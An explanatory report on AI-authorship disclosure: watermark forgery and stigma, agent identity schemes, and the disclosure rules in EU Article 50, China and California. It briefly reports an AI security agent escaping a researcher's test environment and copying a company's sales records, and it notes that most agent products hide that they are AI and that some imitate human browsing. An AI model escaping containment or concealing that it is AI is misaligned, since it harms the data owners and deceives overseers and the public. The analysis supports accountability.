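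People can also forge a watermark on text the model didn't write, because every long text from a watermarked model gives outsiders some information about the pattern. United Nations University cites 2024 work in which researchers at ETH Zurich put false watermarks on human-written text with a success rate of over 80%, for less than $50. They tested earlier schemes that experts had considered secure, so the figures don't show how easily someone could imitate Claude's or OpenAI's current mark. Still, the results are a reason not to let a positive result settle an accusation on its own, especially against a person somebody might want to discredit.

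Puccetti describes a trade-off behind these problems. A watermark that survives editing also survives when somebody adds harmful content, while a signed record is very hard to forge but easy to remove. Using both gives an investigator more evidence, but a person can still delete the signed record and then alter the watermarked text.

### Language help and the problem of stigma

Masnick (2026), writing on the technology blog Techdirt, objects that a yes-or-no mark treats very different uses of AI as the same. People who write in a second language, or who have a disability that makes writing difficult, may use Claude to express their own ideas. Their text can then test positive just like a page of filler that nobody read. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* similarly contrasts empty AI-generated posts with a paper by a scientist who isn't a native English speaker. Businesses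 face a similar problem. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that a press release drafted by people could acquire the mark when Claude translates it or cleans it up.

One argument for watermarks is that readers often have no other evidence of where a text came from. The Scholarly Kitchen (2026), a blog about academic publishing, argues that identifying AI-generated content can build trust. The public seems to agree, at least in principle. In a survey that OpenAI commissioned before 2026, people supported an AI detection tool by four to one. Defenders of watermarks can also point out that readers see no warning on a marked essay, and that light proofreading usually leaves too little of the pattern to detect.

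These replies work better for proofreading than for translation, because a translated essay carries the watermark throughout. The harm to its writer depends on how people with access to a detector use the result. United Nations University doubts that a professor or an employer will read Anthropic's list of limitations before acting on a result. Restricting access to the detector prevents some careless accusations, but it may also leave an accused student unable to repeat the test.

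Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with "General Purpose AI Detectability"* (2026) criticises the EU code for a related reason. Deepfakes, scams and content moderation are different problems, and a single approach to detecting AI content may not suit all of them. Readers of a page like the parking article mainly need to know whether anyone checked the facts, which a watermark can't show. For the translated essay, they need to know whose argument it is. A printed note about the translation would make that clear and explain any later positive result.

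## Identifying the agent and the person behind it

A watermark can link the parking article to a family of models, but it can't identify the agent that published the article or the hobbyist who runs it. The same problem can delay investigations of much more serious incidents. On 30 October 2026, an intruder copied large numbers of sales records from WorkOS, a maker of login software. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* reports that the intruder was an AI security agent that had escaped from a researcher's test environment. WorkOS learned who owned the agent only because the researcher read the company's first notice and came forward. Investigators could not match the evidence to their logs until then.

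Several groups are working on agent identifiers, which are names or keys that let others recognise an agent and look up facts about it. The proposals are easy to confuse because they identify different things.

### What an identifier could identify

At least five things lie behind the parking article:

- The model is the set of trained weights that chose the words. Thousands of other agents may use the same one.
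- The agent's software is a program such as OpenClaw, together with the hobbyist's instructions and the tools and passwords the program can use.
- The running instance is the copy of that software at work on the rented server at a given moment.
- The operator is the hobbyist.
- The person the agent acts for is also the hobbyist. If the hobbyist ran the site as a favour to a residents' association, the agent would be acting for the association.

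Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, make similar distinctions and warn that mixing up the levels leads to solutions that don't fit the problem. For example, a developer's published description of a model doesn't prove that a particular server is running that model. They also cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. If several agents share a key, even the organisation's records may not show which agent did what.

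In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose identifiers for single instances of AI systems, such as one chat session with a model. They compare this with aviation, where the identifier for a particular Boeing 747 also leads to information about other 747s. A business could use an identifier to check an AI system's safety certificates before dealing with it. An investigator could find out whom to question after an incident, and anyone who noticed an agent malfunctioning could find out whom to ask to shut it down. Chan and colleagues expect significant demand for identifiers from such people. They consider identifiers most justified for systems that can have a large effect, for instance by making payments or contacting people.

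An identifier for one session suits an investigator because it leads to one set of logs. Readers would often need an identifier that lasts across sessions. The parking article and the next morning's reply could easily come from different sessions, and session identifiers alone would not show that the same agent produced both. The hobbyist who runs the agent would supply the information attached to its identifier, so somebody else would have to confirm it.

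### Signed web requests

A program that fetches a page or submits a comment normally sends a line naming itself, but any other program can send the same line. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a more reliable method called Web Bot Auth. If the hobbyist's agent used it to post a comment, the process would go like this:

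1. The hobbyist creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a directory at a fixed address on the site's domain.
2. The agent's software signs selected parts of its request with the private key. It adds a line, called Signature-Agent, that shows where to find the directory.
3. The comment service fetches the public key from the directory and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the service knows that the sender had access to a key belonging to that domain. It can then decide whether to accept the comment.

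*Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) says the site no longer has to take "the sender's word for it". But the site learns only which service sent the request. A company that runs one agent service for many customers signs for all of them. *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), a post by Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, describes this as a loss of visibility, since the site can identify the intermediary but not the user behind it.

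A well-identified agent can still behave badly. *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (Cloudflare, October 2026) introduced repeated checks on bots whose identity Cloudflare had already verified. The checks cover whether a bot follows a site's rules for crawlers and slows down when the site reports too many requests.

Some agent services already sign their requests, but the standard for doing so is unfinished. In August 2026, an IETF working group's draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (IETF, 2026), replaced an earlier draft by two individuals, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026). The working group's version was still a draft in September.

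### Delegation credentials

In the example, the comment service can't distinguish the agent from the hobbyist because both use the same password. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed a delegation credential to solve this problem. It extends OAuth, the system that lets an app use part of someone's account without knowing the password. The service receives three signed data files, called tokens:

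- The user token identifies the hobbyist, and comes from a company where the hobbyist has an account.
- The agent token identifies and describes the agent.
- The delegation token links the other two and lists what the agent may do. The hobbyist can withdraw it.

The delegation token might allow the agent to answer comments on the hobbyist's site until 31 December. The service could then mark the reply at 7.42 as the agent's, and stop the agent from deleting other people's comments. Software can easily check the type of action, but it can't easily check whether the answer about the station car park went beyond the hobbyist's instructions. If the hobbyist still gives the agent the password, the agent can bypass these controls.

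*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a later report for the OpenID Foundation, concludes that existing OAuth tools work well when an agent stays within one organisation's systems, but less well when it deals with several organisations or runs unattended for a long time. It also predicts that people who receive thousands of permission requests will approve them by reflex.

Delegation from one agent to another is also an unsolved problem. Each agent in the chain should get no more authority than the one before it, but according to Otsuka and colleagues, no deployed standard could verify such a chain as of April 2026.

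### Identifiers that operators create themselves

South, Marro and colleagues rely on a company to vouch for the user. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, wanted agents to identify themselves to each other without a central provider. Their system uses decentralised identifiers, which people create for themselves, and verifiable credentials, which are signed statements by an issuer about the holder of an identifier. For the hobbyist's agent, it would work as follows:

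1. The hobbyist creates two pairs of keys. One controls the identifier, and the agent uses the other for everyday signing. The hobbyist records the identifier and both public keys on a blockchain, a shared public ledger.
2. The agent asks issuers for credentials about its origin, model, tools and abilities. An issuer tests each claim before signing. To check the model, it sends a fresh prompt and looks for that model's watermark in the answer.
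3. When a second agent wants to deal with the first, it sends a random number that it has never used before. The first agent signs a reply containing the number and its credentials, so nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one.
4. The second agent looks up the public key and checks the signature, the number, the expiry dates and whether it trusts the issuers.
5. It can also set a small task to see whether the first agent's tools work, and compare hashes of their conversation to see whether either side has lost part of it.

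Xu and colleagues tested AgentDID on Sepolia, a practice version of the Ethereum blockchain. Checks took seconds, and the blockchain fees came to less than a dollar. The system is still a research prototype, and its security proof assumes that the person who sets up the identifier and the issuers all act correctly.

That assumption doesn't cover an operator who wants to deceive people. The hobbyist could send the issuer's test prompts to one model and use another to write the articles. The model test also needs a watermark that the issuer can detect, but Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to their detectors. Identifiers are also very easy to create, so a hobbyist with a bad reputation could abandon one and make another.

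### Domain names as identities

The hobbyist already has one identifier that readers can see, which is the site's domain name. The Agent Name Service (ANS) builds on the Domain Name System, the internet's directory of such names. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) first proposed it as a universal directory for finding agents securely. Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, turned the idea into a detailed protocol:

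1. The hobbyist asks a registration authority to register the agent under the site's domain.
2. The authority tests whether the hobbyist controls the domain, for example by asking for a certain value in its records.
3. The authority provides an identity certificate for one version of the agent, under a name such as "ans://v1.0.0.desk.example.com". An ordinary server certificate covers the domain itself.
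4. It enters the registration in a public log that allows additions but no changes or deletions.
5. Another program can check the certificates before dealing with the agent. For more assurance, it can check the domain's own records and the log as well.

Every change to the agent's software requires a new version number and a new identity certificate. The log therefore records which version the hobbyist declared and when, but it can't prove that the server is running that version. The registration names whoever controls the domain, and proof of legal identity is optional.

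Supporters have described the system more favorably. Sine (2026), in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, writes that the Agent Name Service (ANS) lets businesses verify who operates an agent and whether its software matches the registered version. In June the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced that people would also be able to check an agent's permissions. The project's own website, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, describes a narrower role, in which ANS establishes identity and applications "still decide what a peer may do".

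Sine is an executive at GoDaddy, which sells domain names and contributed to ANS, and the article discloses this interest. A system that gives agents domain-based names could increase demand for GoDaddy's products, which is a reason to read the article's claims carefully but not a technical objection to the system. Using domains also has an advantage, since most publishers already have a domain.

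ANS became a project of the Linux Foundation on 10 November 2026, with eleven supporting organisations and seven specification documents, which are still drafts. CircleID mentions a June security review that found the project's sample software used mock cryptography for demonstration. ANS also has competitors; Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben* counts about half a dozen proposals, including one from Verisign and one called DNSid from Identity Digital. Both companies run domain registries.

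Government standards are at an earlier stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a concept paper on agent identity that focuses on five areas, and it began a wider initiative on agent standards in February 2026. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the concept paper gave no guidance on implementation as of April.

### From the request to the page

Suppose a comment service checks an agent's signed request and accepts its reply. Someone who reads the reply later sees only its text and a name. The service may have deleted the signature, and the signature probably covered the request's address and time but not the text. Under the general standard for signing web requests, a signature covers the text only if the sender includes a hash of it among the signed parts. Unless the service has kept a signature that covers the text and shows it to readers, they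 have to trust the service's records.

The agent published the article by saving a file on the hobbyist's own server, so no outside service received a request it could verify. AgentDID's live challenge doesn't help either, because a saved page can't respond to one, and the agent that responds in March may not be the one that wrote the article.

A signature kept with the page would close much of this gap. The agent could sign the finished text with the key it uses for its requests, and store the signature, its identifier and a time stamp beside the article. In March, a reader's software could check that this key had signed these words. It would also need evidence that the key belonged to the agent at the time of signing, since the hobbyist may have replaced it later. A permanent public log like the one in ANS could provide that evidence, though the ANS protocol covers connections between agents,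 not the signing of articles.

Even then, the signature would show who or what approved the text for publication, not who composed it. The developer could also sign everything its model returns. This second signature would show that the model had produced the exact text, but not that it had composed it, because a user can ask a model to repeat something word for word.

Le Fil IA's *Le standard ANS fait du nom de domaine l'identité des agents IA* (2026), an article about ANS on a French AI news site, states that the site's agents wrote it, a second model checked the sources online, and no human read it before publication. This tells readers how the page was reviewed, which none of these identifiers does, and the admission is believable because it is unflattering. The statement doesn't identify the model or the particular agent. A signature would let readers connect a copy elsewhere with the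 site if the copy kept the signature and the exact text.

### When an agent changes, multiplies or moves

If the hobbyist replaces a commercial model with one on a home computer, the domain and its keys can stay the same, and a site that checks signed requests would not detect the change. Under ANS the hobbyist should register a new version, but the log would show the change only if they did. In AgentDID, the credential for the old model would still pass the check until it expired. A developer might also update the model under the same name without the hobbyist noticing. Each article would therefore need its own record of the model that wrote it.

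Copying is harder to handle. If someone copies everything on the server, including the private key, two agents can sign as "Town Desk" and no reader can tell them apart. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can ensure an instance is unique without tying it to hardware, such as a chip that signs messages but never releases the key. That would stop a thief from signing on another machine, but the hobbyist could still let fifty agents use the same chip, though one person would at least be responsible for all fifty.

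A sale may be the most misleading case. A parking company could buy the site and keep its name, key and writing style, but tell the agent to play down complaints about fines. Sine gives a similar example, in which a supplier buys the agent that its customers use to compare suppliers. ANS can detect a change of control in three ways. The authority repeats its test of who controls the domain, a monitor watches the registrar's public record of the domain's owner, and a registration by a new operator conflicts with the old one. Once a change is detected, the authority must revoke the old registration.

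But if the parking company takes over the hobbyist's accounts and leaves the registrar's details unchanged, these checks may all miss the change. DNSid is meant to keep an accountable party traceable when the key or domain owner changes, but it would also need information about the sale. The date of the sale matters too, because the hobbyist should remain linked to the articles published before it and the company to those published afterward.

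### What agents disclose by default

All of these methods work only if an agent presents its credentials, and few agents do. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agent products and found that most did not by default tell users, or anyone else they dealt with, that they were AI. Some imitated human browsing. The index relies largely on public documents, so it may have missed disclosures that developers had not documented. It also doesn't cover what hobbyists do with free software.

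Some agents go unidentified without anyone intending to hide them. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, points out that an agent working in a person's own browser can send the same cookies, account details and device signals as that person. The site can then tell which account is in use but not whether a human is clicking. Loosemore therefore advises organisations not to depend on recognising agents, and to protect important actions with limits, fresh confirmation from the person and a way to undo mistakes. A comment service could similarly limit how many comments any account may post in an hour, whether or not it suspects an agent.

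### Should every publishing agent have a verified person behind it?

If agents rarely identify themselves voluntarily, an obvious response is to require it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Agents can publish false or harmful pages in large numbers without anyone reading them first.
2. People harmed by such a page need to reach someone who can correct it, stop the agent and make good the damage.
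3. Voluntary identifiers often won't lead to that person, because the operators who do the most harm have the least reason to use them.
4. A rule linking every publishing agent to a verified person would usually lead to someone responsible, at an acceptable cost.
5. So there should be such a rule.

The first three premises are fairly secure, and the WorkOS case illustrates the second. Most objections are to the fourth.

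The most practical objection to an identification rule is that it would miss many operators who run their own software. A commercial agent service can ask its customers for identification, but nobody can ask a person who installs a free agent and a downloaded model at home. That person can also publish the agent's articles as ordinary human writing, or pay someone else to register. The rule would then mostly identify people who had little to hide. A government could close this gap by making hosts and registrars verify everyone who publishes, but the rule would then cover all writers, including those who don't use agents.

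Anonymity is a problem even without that step. An employee exposing wrongdoing may need an agent's help to write in another language or disguise a recognisable style. An anonymous writer who uses no AI could also be falsely accused of running an unregistered agent, the same danger Lamo and Calo saw in bot labels.

A register that links people to their agents would make surveillance easier. It could reveal who publishes criticism of a government, what a person is interested in and how often they post. Even if the authorities used it only for serious complaints, a data breach could expose everyone in it.

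Verification would bar people from legally running a publishing agent if they have no official papers or come from countries whose documents an issuer doesn't accept. Small operators might struggle with costs that a large company could easily afford. If a few companies decided which credentials to accept, they could control who publishes with an agent.

Supporters can answer that a rule doesn't need to catch everyone. Licence plates help to trace drivers even though some criminals use false ones. Verification would also make mass registration more expensive and help people trace a careless operator who harmed them. These are good arguments for requiring identification from agents that move money or contact thousands of people, but they are much weaker for a hobby site about a town council, where the possible harm is smaller and the domain records may already lead to the operator.

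Some designs are meant to make operators reachable without naming them in public. In identity escrow, a trusted body checks the hobbyist's name and issues a credential under the pseudonym "Town Desk", which is the only name readers see. The body could forward readers' complaints, and would reveal the hobbyist's name only under conditions set in advance, such as a court order. It could also split the record with a second body so that neither could identify the hobbyist alone. This protects an operator from angry readers and casual snooping, but less so from a government that can give orders to both bodies.

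*Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a different design, a Hashed User ID that lets a site act on a single account behind a shared agent service. A comment service could use it to block one abusive customer without blocking the rest or learning anyone's name. To protect privacy, the agent company would need to use a secret in computing the identifier, so that a site couldn't test a list of known email addresses against it. The company would also need to give each site a different identifier, so that sites couldn't match their records of the same customer.

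### Certifying humans instead

Because dishonest operators won't label their agents, *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for people to prove that they are human without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government or another trusted institution, checks that an applicant is a real person and gives each person only one credential. The check may be biometric but doesn't have to be.

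The person can then use the credential on a website. Their device proves cryptographically that it holds a valid credential without showing which one, and the website receives a pseudonym that works only there. The website can use this pseudonym to recognise the person on later visits, but can't match it with their pseudonym on another site, even with the issuer's help.

Limiting each person to one credential helps most against bulk abuse. Nagli had a single agent register a huge number of accounts on Moltbook. If the site had required a credential from a single issuer and allowed one account per credential, the agent could have registered only one account. With several issuers, a person might collect a few credentials and open an account with each. An anonymous critic accused of being a bot could also use a credential to respond without giving a name.

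Personhood credentials have weaknesses of their own. People can sell or lend them, and thieves can steal them. Websites may treat people who can't or won't get one as machines. Issuers could also gain a great deal of power over who can take part online, which is one reason to have more than one issuer.

A credential also doesn't show who wrote a particular text, since the hobbyist could let the agent use one for every comment. Adler and colleagues see a legitimate use for letting an agent do this, because the credential could show that it acts for a real person. The comment service would then know that a person was behind the account at 7.42, but not whether that person had read the reply.

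## Legal duties to disclose AI authorship

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required some of the disclosures that companies and operators rarely volunteer. The rules are in Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. They divide the work between providers, who put an AI system on the market or into service under their own name, and deployers, who use a system under their own authority. Three of the duties matter for a page like the parking article:

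| Duty | Who owes it | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | Provider | This is already obvious |
| Mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it | Provider | The system only does standard editing or makes no substantial change |
| Label published AI-generated text on matters of public interest | Deployer | A person reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility |

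The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) explain how the Commission interprets each duty. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

If the hobbyist lives in an EU country and uses a finished agent that a company sells under its own brand, the company is the provider.

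### What the agent must tell the reader

A single question and answer can count as an interaction under Article 50, so the company must design its agent to tell the reader at 7.42 that an AI is replying. The European Commission says agents should also disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting", so that people know who delegated the task and who is accountable for it. A company often can't predict where its customers will use an agent, in which case it should instruct the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person.

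A reply that began "I'm an AI agent answering for", followed by the hobbyist's name, would meet both demands. Signing it "Town Desk assistant" would not be enough, because the Commission considers generic words like "assistant" too ambiguous. The Commission also rejects relying solely on a clause in the terms and conditions, a general notice that the site's services use AI, or an invisible watermark. The agent must also disclose that it is an AI whenever somebody asks.

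The Commission limits the exception for obvious cases to situations where there is almost no doubt that people are dealing with an AI agent. It doesn't accept that people recognise agents merely because they know agents exist. A comment box open to the whole town would be unlikely to qualify. The hobbyist wouldn't need to give notice if they properly reviewed the reply and sent it themselves, but having the option to step in isn't enough.

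The demand to name the person behind the agent has a weaker legal basis. Article 50, which Certifico's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reprints in Italian, requires only that people know they are dealing with an AI system. A court could decide that an agent complies by disclosing only that. The guidelines also leave open whether a pseudonym such as "Town Desk" would be enough, which matters to operators with good reasons for staying anonymous. They suggest the EU's digital identity wallets as one way to verify an agent's identity and authority, an idea similar to the delegation credentials researchers have proposed.

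### Marking the agent's text

The company must also make sure that software can recognise the parking article as AI-generated. According to the European Commission, this duty covers text, images, audio and video that an agent produces for people to perceive. It doesn't cover the model's intermediate reasoning, the requests an agent sends to websites, or source code, such as any script the agent might write to watch the council's results page.

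The one-sentence reply is text for people to read, so the duty covers it in principle. But it is too short for the EU's voluntary code of practice to require a watermark, so the reader may have to rely on the agent's notice alone.

Text does not need a mark when a system corrects grammar or makes other changes that leave the meaning substantially the same. Summaries and substantial rewrites need one, so the second agent's reworded copy of the parking article would need to be marked.

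The guidelines list AI-generated translations among the minor changes that need no machine-readable mark, so the hobbyist's Portuguese essay could legally appear in English without one. A model that watermarks its output would probably mark it anyway. For the visible label, however, the guidelines give a translation as an example of exempt text only where a person has reviewed it. An unreviewed translation of an essay on local politics might therefore need a visible label even though it needs no machine-readable mark.

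Article 50 also requires marked content to be detectable. The Commission interprets this to mean that people who may come across the content must be able to check whether it is AI-generated. Most readers of the parking article cannot yet do so, because access to the text detectors is restricted.

Even a successful test wouldn't identify the hobbyist. The Commission says the marking duty focuses on how content came about, "not on who created the content", and tells providers not to process information about the creator for this purpose. This protects writers' privacy, but it also means readers can't learn from the mandatory mark whom to contact.

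### When the hobbyist assembles the agent

The original example involves no finished product. The hobbyist combines free agent software with a model that a company serves through an API, so at least three parties could be the provider.

Article 50 applies to AI systems and doesn't explicitly cover models, so it may not bind the model's developer, who is the most obvious candidate for the duty to mark output. The European Commission encourages, but does not require, companies that supply only a model to mark its output.

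Another candidate is the group that publishes the agent software. Free and open-source AI systems must comply with Article 50, but free components that aren't themselves AI systems don't have to. Agent software that comes without a model could plausibly count as either.

A hobbyist who builds an agent for personal use might count as a provider. A private individual can be a provider, and so can someone who builds a system for their own use, though the Commission's examples of own use are all organisations. Oddly, a hobbyist who did count as a provider would have to mark the article and make the agent identify itself, but wouldn't have to tell readers that an AI wrote the article, because the exemption for personal use covers only the duties of deployers.

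The guidelines don't discuss this situation, but they let a provider rely on a mark that the model's developer has already added. A hobbyist using a watermarked Claude model would therefore have little more marking to do. Someone running an unmarked model at home would have no developer's mark to rely on.

### A page written for other agents

Agents also publish for each other. The hobbyist's agent might keep a list of current parking charges, written in plain sentences, at a public address where other people's agents can fetch it before a trip. The hobbyist intends the list for software, but anyone who opens the address can read it.

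In one passage, the European Commission exempts content that nobody intends people to interpret, verify or act on, which would favour the hobbyist. In another, it exempts output that passes exclusively between machines "without any exposure to humans", which would not cover the public page once someone has read it.

The stricter test fits the purpose of the law better, because a driver who finds the page through a search engine can be misled about its origin just as a reader of the article can. A test based on intention alone would also let publishers avoid marking their pages by declaring that they were meant for machines. The file format shouldn't make much difference. The guidelines exempt code written in a markup language, such as HTML, but putting an article in HTML tags doesn't turn its sentences into code.

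Posts on Moltbook should need marks for the same reason, since agents write them for each other but people also read them. The duty to announce an AI system applies less easily there, because people can't reply and so don't interact with the agents. If another agent fetches the list of parking charges to answer its user's question, that agent's provider is responsible for telling the user that an AI is answering.

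### Labelling text on matters of public interest

The deployer is responsible for the visible label. The duty clearly covers the parking article, since the European Commission's first example is an AI-generated summary on a newspaper's website of an article about a town council's decision. Text counts as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it, whether or not they pay. Text shared only in a small private chat group doesn't count.

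The agent's reply could also need a label. The guidelines exclude short texts that don't materially communicate knowledge, opinions or facts, but a sentence about who must pay at the station communicates a fact.

Readers must be able to notice the label without special tools by the time they first see the text. A line at the top of the article would meet this requirement. Readers don't see a watermark or an `ai-disclosure` attribute in the page's code, so neither would be enough.

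A deployer can leave the label off if two conditions hold: the text has had human review or editorial control, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. It must include checking the facts. Several ways of handling the parking article would give different results:

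- The hobbyist skims the draft and presses "approve". This is too superficial to count.
- A second model checks the figures and the hobbyist corrects the grammar. This doesn't count either, because no person has examined the substance.
- The hobbyist compares every figure with the council's announcement and is ready to reject the draft. This is probably enough, although the reference to professional judgement leaves some doubt about amateurs.
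- The hobbyist checks the draft thoroughly on Tuesday, and the agent changes a figure by itself on Wednesday. The exception no longer applies, because a substantive change by AI came after the review.

Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including the review. The Commission says the identity and contact details of whoever holds this responsibility should be public and easy to find, for example in a website's legal notice. A publisher may name a function, such as the editor-in-chief, instead of an individual.

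Under this part of Article 50 of the EU AI Act, a publisher who checks an article must name someone readers can contact but needn't mention AI, while one who checks nothing must mention AI but needn't name anyone. Readers of an unchecked article would therefore learn from the label that no human had vouched for it, but not where to send a complaint. Other laws may require some websites to give contact details.

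### Hobbyists, paying sites and hosts

The labelling duty probably doesn't apply to a hobbyist who earns nothing from the site. The AI Act exempts people who use AI in a "purely personal, non-professional activity", and the European Commission's examples include an individual who spreads deepfakes on social media, so the exemption can cover content with a very large audience. The Commission seems to have considered a narrower exemption. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) reported that under the May draft of the guidelines, individuals might have to disclose public deepfakes on matters of public interest.

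According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a person who regularly gains an economic benefit is acting professionally and counts as a deployer. If the hobbyist accepted advertising that paid every month, the next unreviewed article would need a label, even if the wording and readers were the same as before. A single donation probably wouldn't have that effect. Running the site for a residents' association could end the exemption even without income, because the hobbyist would no longer be acting in a purely personal capacity.

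The server company and the comment service are not deployers, because they only pass on what others create and have no authority over how the hobbyist uses the agent. The guidelines strongly encourage hosts to preserve marks and labels but don't make them liable under the AI Act for failing to. A host can add a label without becoming a deployer. If it used its own agent to write posts, it would be a deployer of that agent.

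### The Code of Practice

Article 50 specifies what providers and deployers must achieve but leaves most of the technical detail open. Six independent experts led the drafting of a voluntary code to supply that detail, with input from more than 187 participants, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Commission published the code on 10 June 2026. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, later found it adequate.

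The first section is for providers, who commit to marking their output, offering a way to detect the marks, meeting quality standards, and documenting and testing their methods. Most content needs two layers of marking, signed metadata and a watermark. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that free-form text needs only one layer because it can't carry metadata. A parking article that passes through a comment box or an email can therefore comply with a watermark alone.

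The metadata commitment matters more for files. The code names no product, but IPTC (2026) concludes that only C2PA's standard currently meets the code's description. Where feasible, signatories' systems must also keep existing metadata marks on material that users input, and signatories' terms must forbid users from removing metadata from AI-generated content.

Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. They could, for example, run a shared detector or put a public marker in the content showing which company's detector to use. A local newspaper could then test an article without trying every company's detector.

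The second section is for deployers and covers labels, internal procedures, artistic deepfakes and the review of text. It comes with three optional EU icons. The icon for fully AI-generated content suits the parking article unless the article includes the hobbyist's own paragraph about fines. In that case, the icon for partly modified content doesn't quite fit either, because it is for human work that AI has altered. The hobbyist could use the basic icon and add a short note that the article mixes human and AI writing.

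Publishers who rely on human review have to identify the person with editorial responsibility and document how their review process works, but they don't have to record each review. News organisations can use their existing editorial procedures, according to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and the European Commission listed 266 on 18 November. Of these, 103 signed the section for providers and 219 signed the section for deployers, so 56 signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI are among the providers. The list doesn't include xAI or the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose downloadable models can run without any company's watermark.

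Companies that don't sign the code must still comply with Article 50 and show that their own methods are adequate. The Commission suggests that they compare those methods with the code point by point. Signing makes compliance easier to show but doesn't guarantee it.

### Deadlines, fines and enforcement

Providers of systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking content. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) noted the end of this grace period. The grace period did not apply to the agent's notice or the deployer's label, both of which became compulsory in August. Deployers don't have to label text they published before then. But if the hobbyist's agent wrote an article in July and a professional site published it in September, the site would need to label it.

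The maximum fine is €15 million or, for a business, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is the lower of the two figures. If a hobbyist's site earned €2,000 a year from advertising and counted as a small business, the maximum fine would be €60. A fine that small would hardly deter anyone, though an order to change the page might.

National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, and AI built into the largest platforms and search engines. A complaint about a missing label on the hobbyist's site would normally go to the national authority.

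National enforcement authorities are still getting started. 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Poland's AI office, which opened on 28 October, as the first fully established national enforcement body. The office can inspect companies, order them to fix violations or stop using a system, and impose fines. No authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 50 by early December.

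### China's labelling measures

China's rules took effect on 1 September 2025, eleven months before Article 50. They cover text, images, audio and video, and use two kinds of label. A visible label on text can be words or a symbol at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in between. An embedded label in the file's metadata records that the content is AI-generated, along with the service provider's name or code and a content number.

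The embedded label can therefore lead an investigator to a company and perhaps to a particular record in its files, which the EU's mark is not meant to do. The label is also easier to lose, because copying text does not copy its metadata.

The biggest difference concerns platforms. Chinese platforms that distribute content must check uploaded files for embedded labels and add a notice for readers, which varies with the evidence:

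- If the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the notice states this as a fact.
- If there is no such metadata but the user declares the content AI-generated, the notice says that it may be.
- If there is neither, but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of AI, the notice says that the content is suspected of being AI-generated.

Users who post AI-generated content on a platform must declare it. The measures don't exempt hobbyists, as the EU does, or text that an editor has reviewed. A comment service under these rules would need to label the agent's reply, whereas in the EU it can leave the labeling to others.

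Giving platforms this job covers many operators who would never label anything themselves. But the "suspected" notice depends on detection that can be wrong, so a person who writes in a plain, regular style could get an AI notice on their own work. A provider can supply content without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling, but the provider must then keep records of the request for at least six months.

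### California's AI Transparency Act

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024. It was due to apply from 1 January 2026, but the legislature postponed it to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 of the EU AI Act took effect. The California act applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than one million monthly users and are accessible in California. These companies must offer a free detection tool, give users the option of a visible label, and embed a hidden disclosure with the company's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier.

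These requirements apply only to images, video and audio, so neither the parking article nor the reply would need a label under the act. An AI-generated photograph in the article could need a hidden disclosure if a large company's system had made it. From 2027, large platforms will also have to look for such disclosures and show them to users. California's older BOT Act covers text, but only where someone uses a bot to deceive people in order to influence a sale or a vote.

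A company that violates the transparency act can face a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. Like China's embedded label, the hidden disclosure identifies the company behind the system but doesn't have to identify the person who used it.

### Objections to the EU rules

The exemption for personal use is hard to justify from the reader's side. If a site gives the wrong parking charge, the mistake costs a driver the same whether or not the site carries advertising, and a hobbyist's agent can publish as many articles as a small newspaper. One reason for the exemption is that the AI Act mainly regulates products and professional activity. Applying it to everyone would make authorities supervise the private speech of millions of people, including those who use AI for help with a second language. The provider also keeps its duties when the operator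 is exempt.

That last reason is weaker than it seems for text, because most readers can't check a text watermark. An exemption based on a site's audience size would match the risk more closely than one based on income, but it would be harder to apply because an article can spread overnight without its author finding out.

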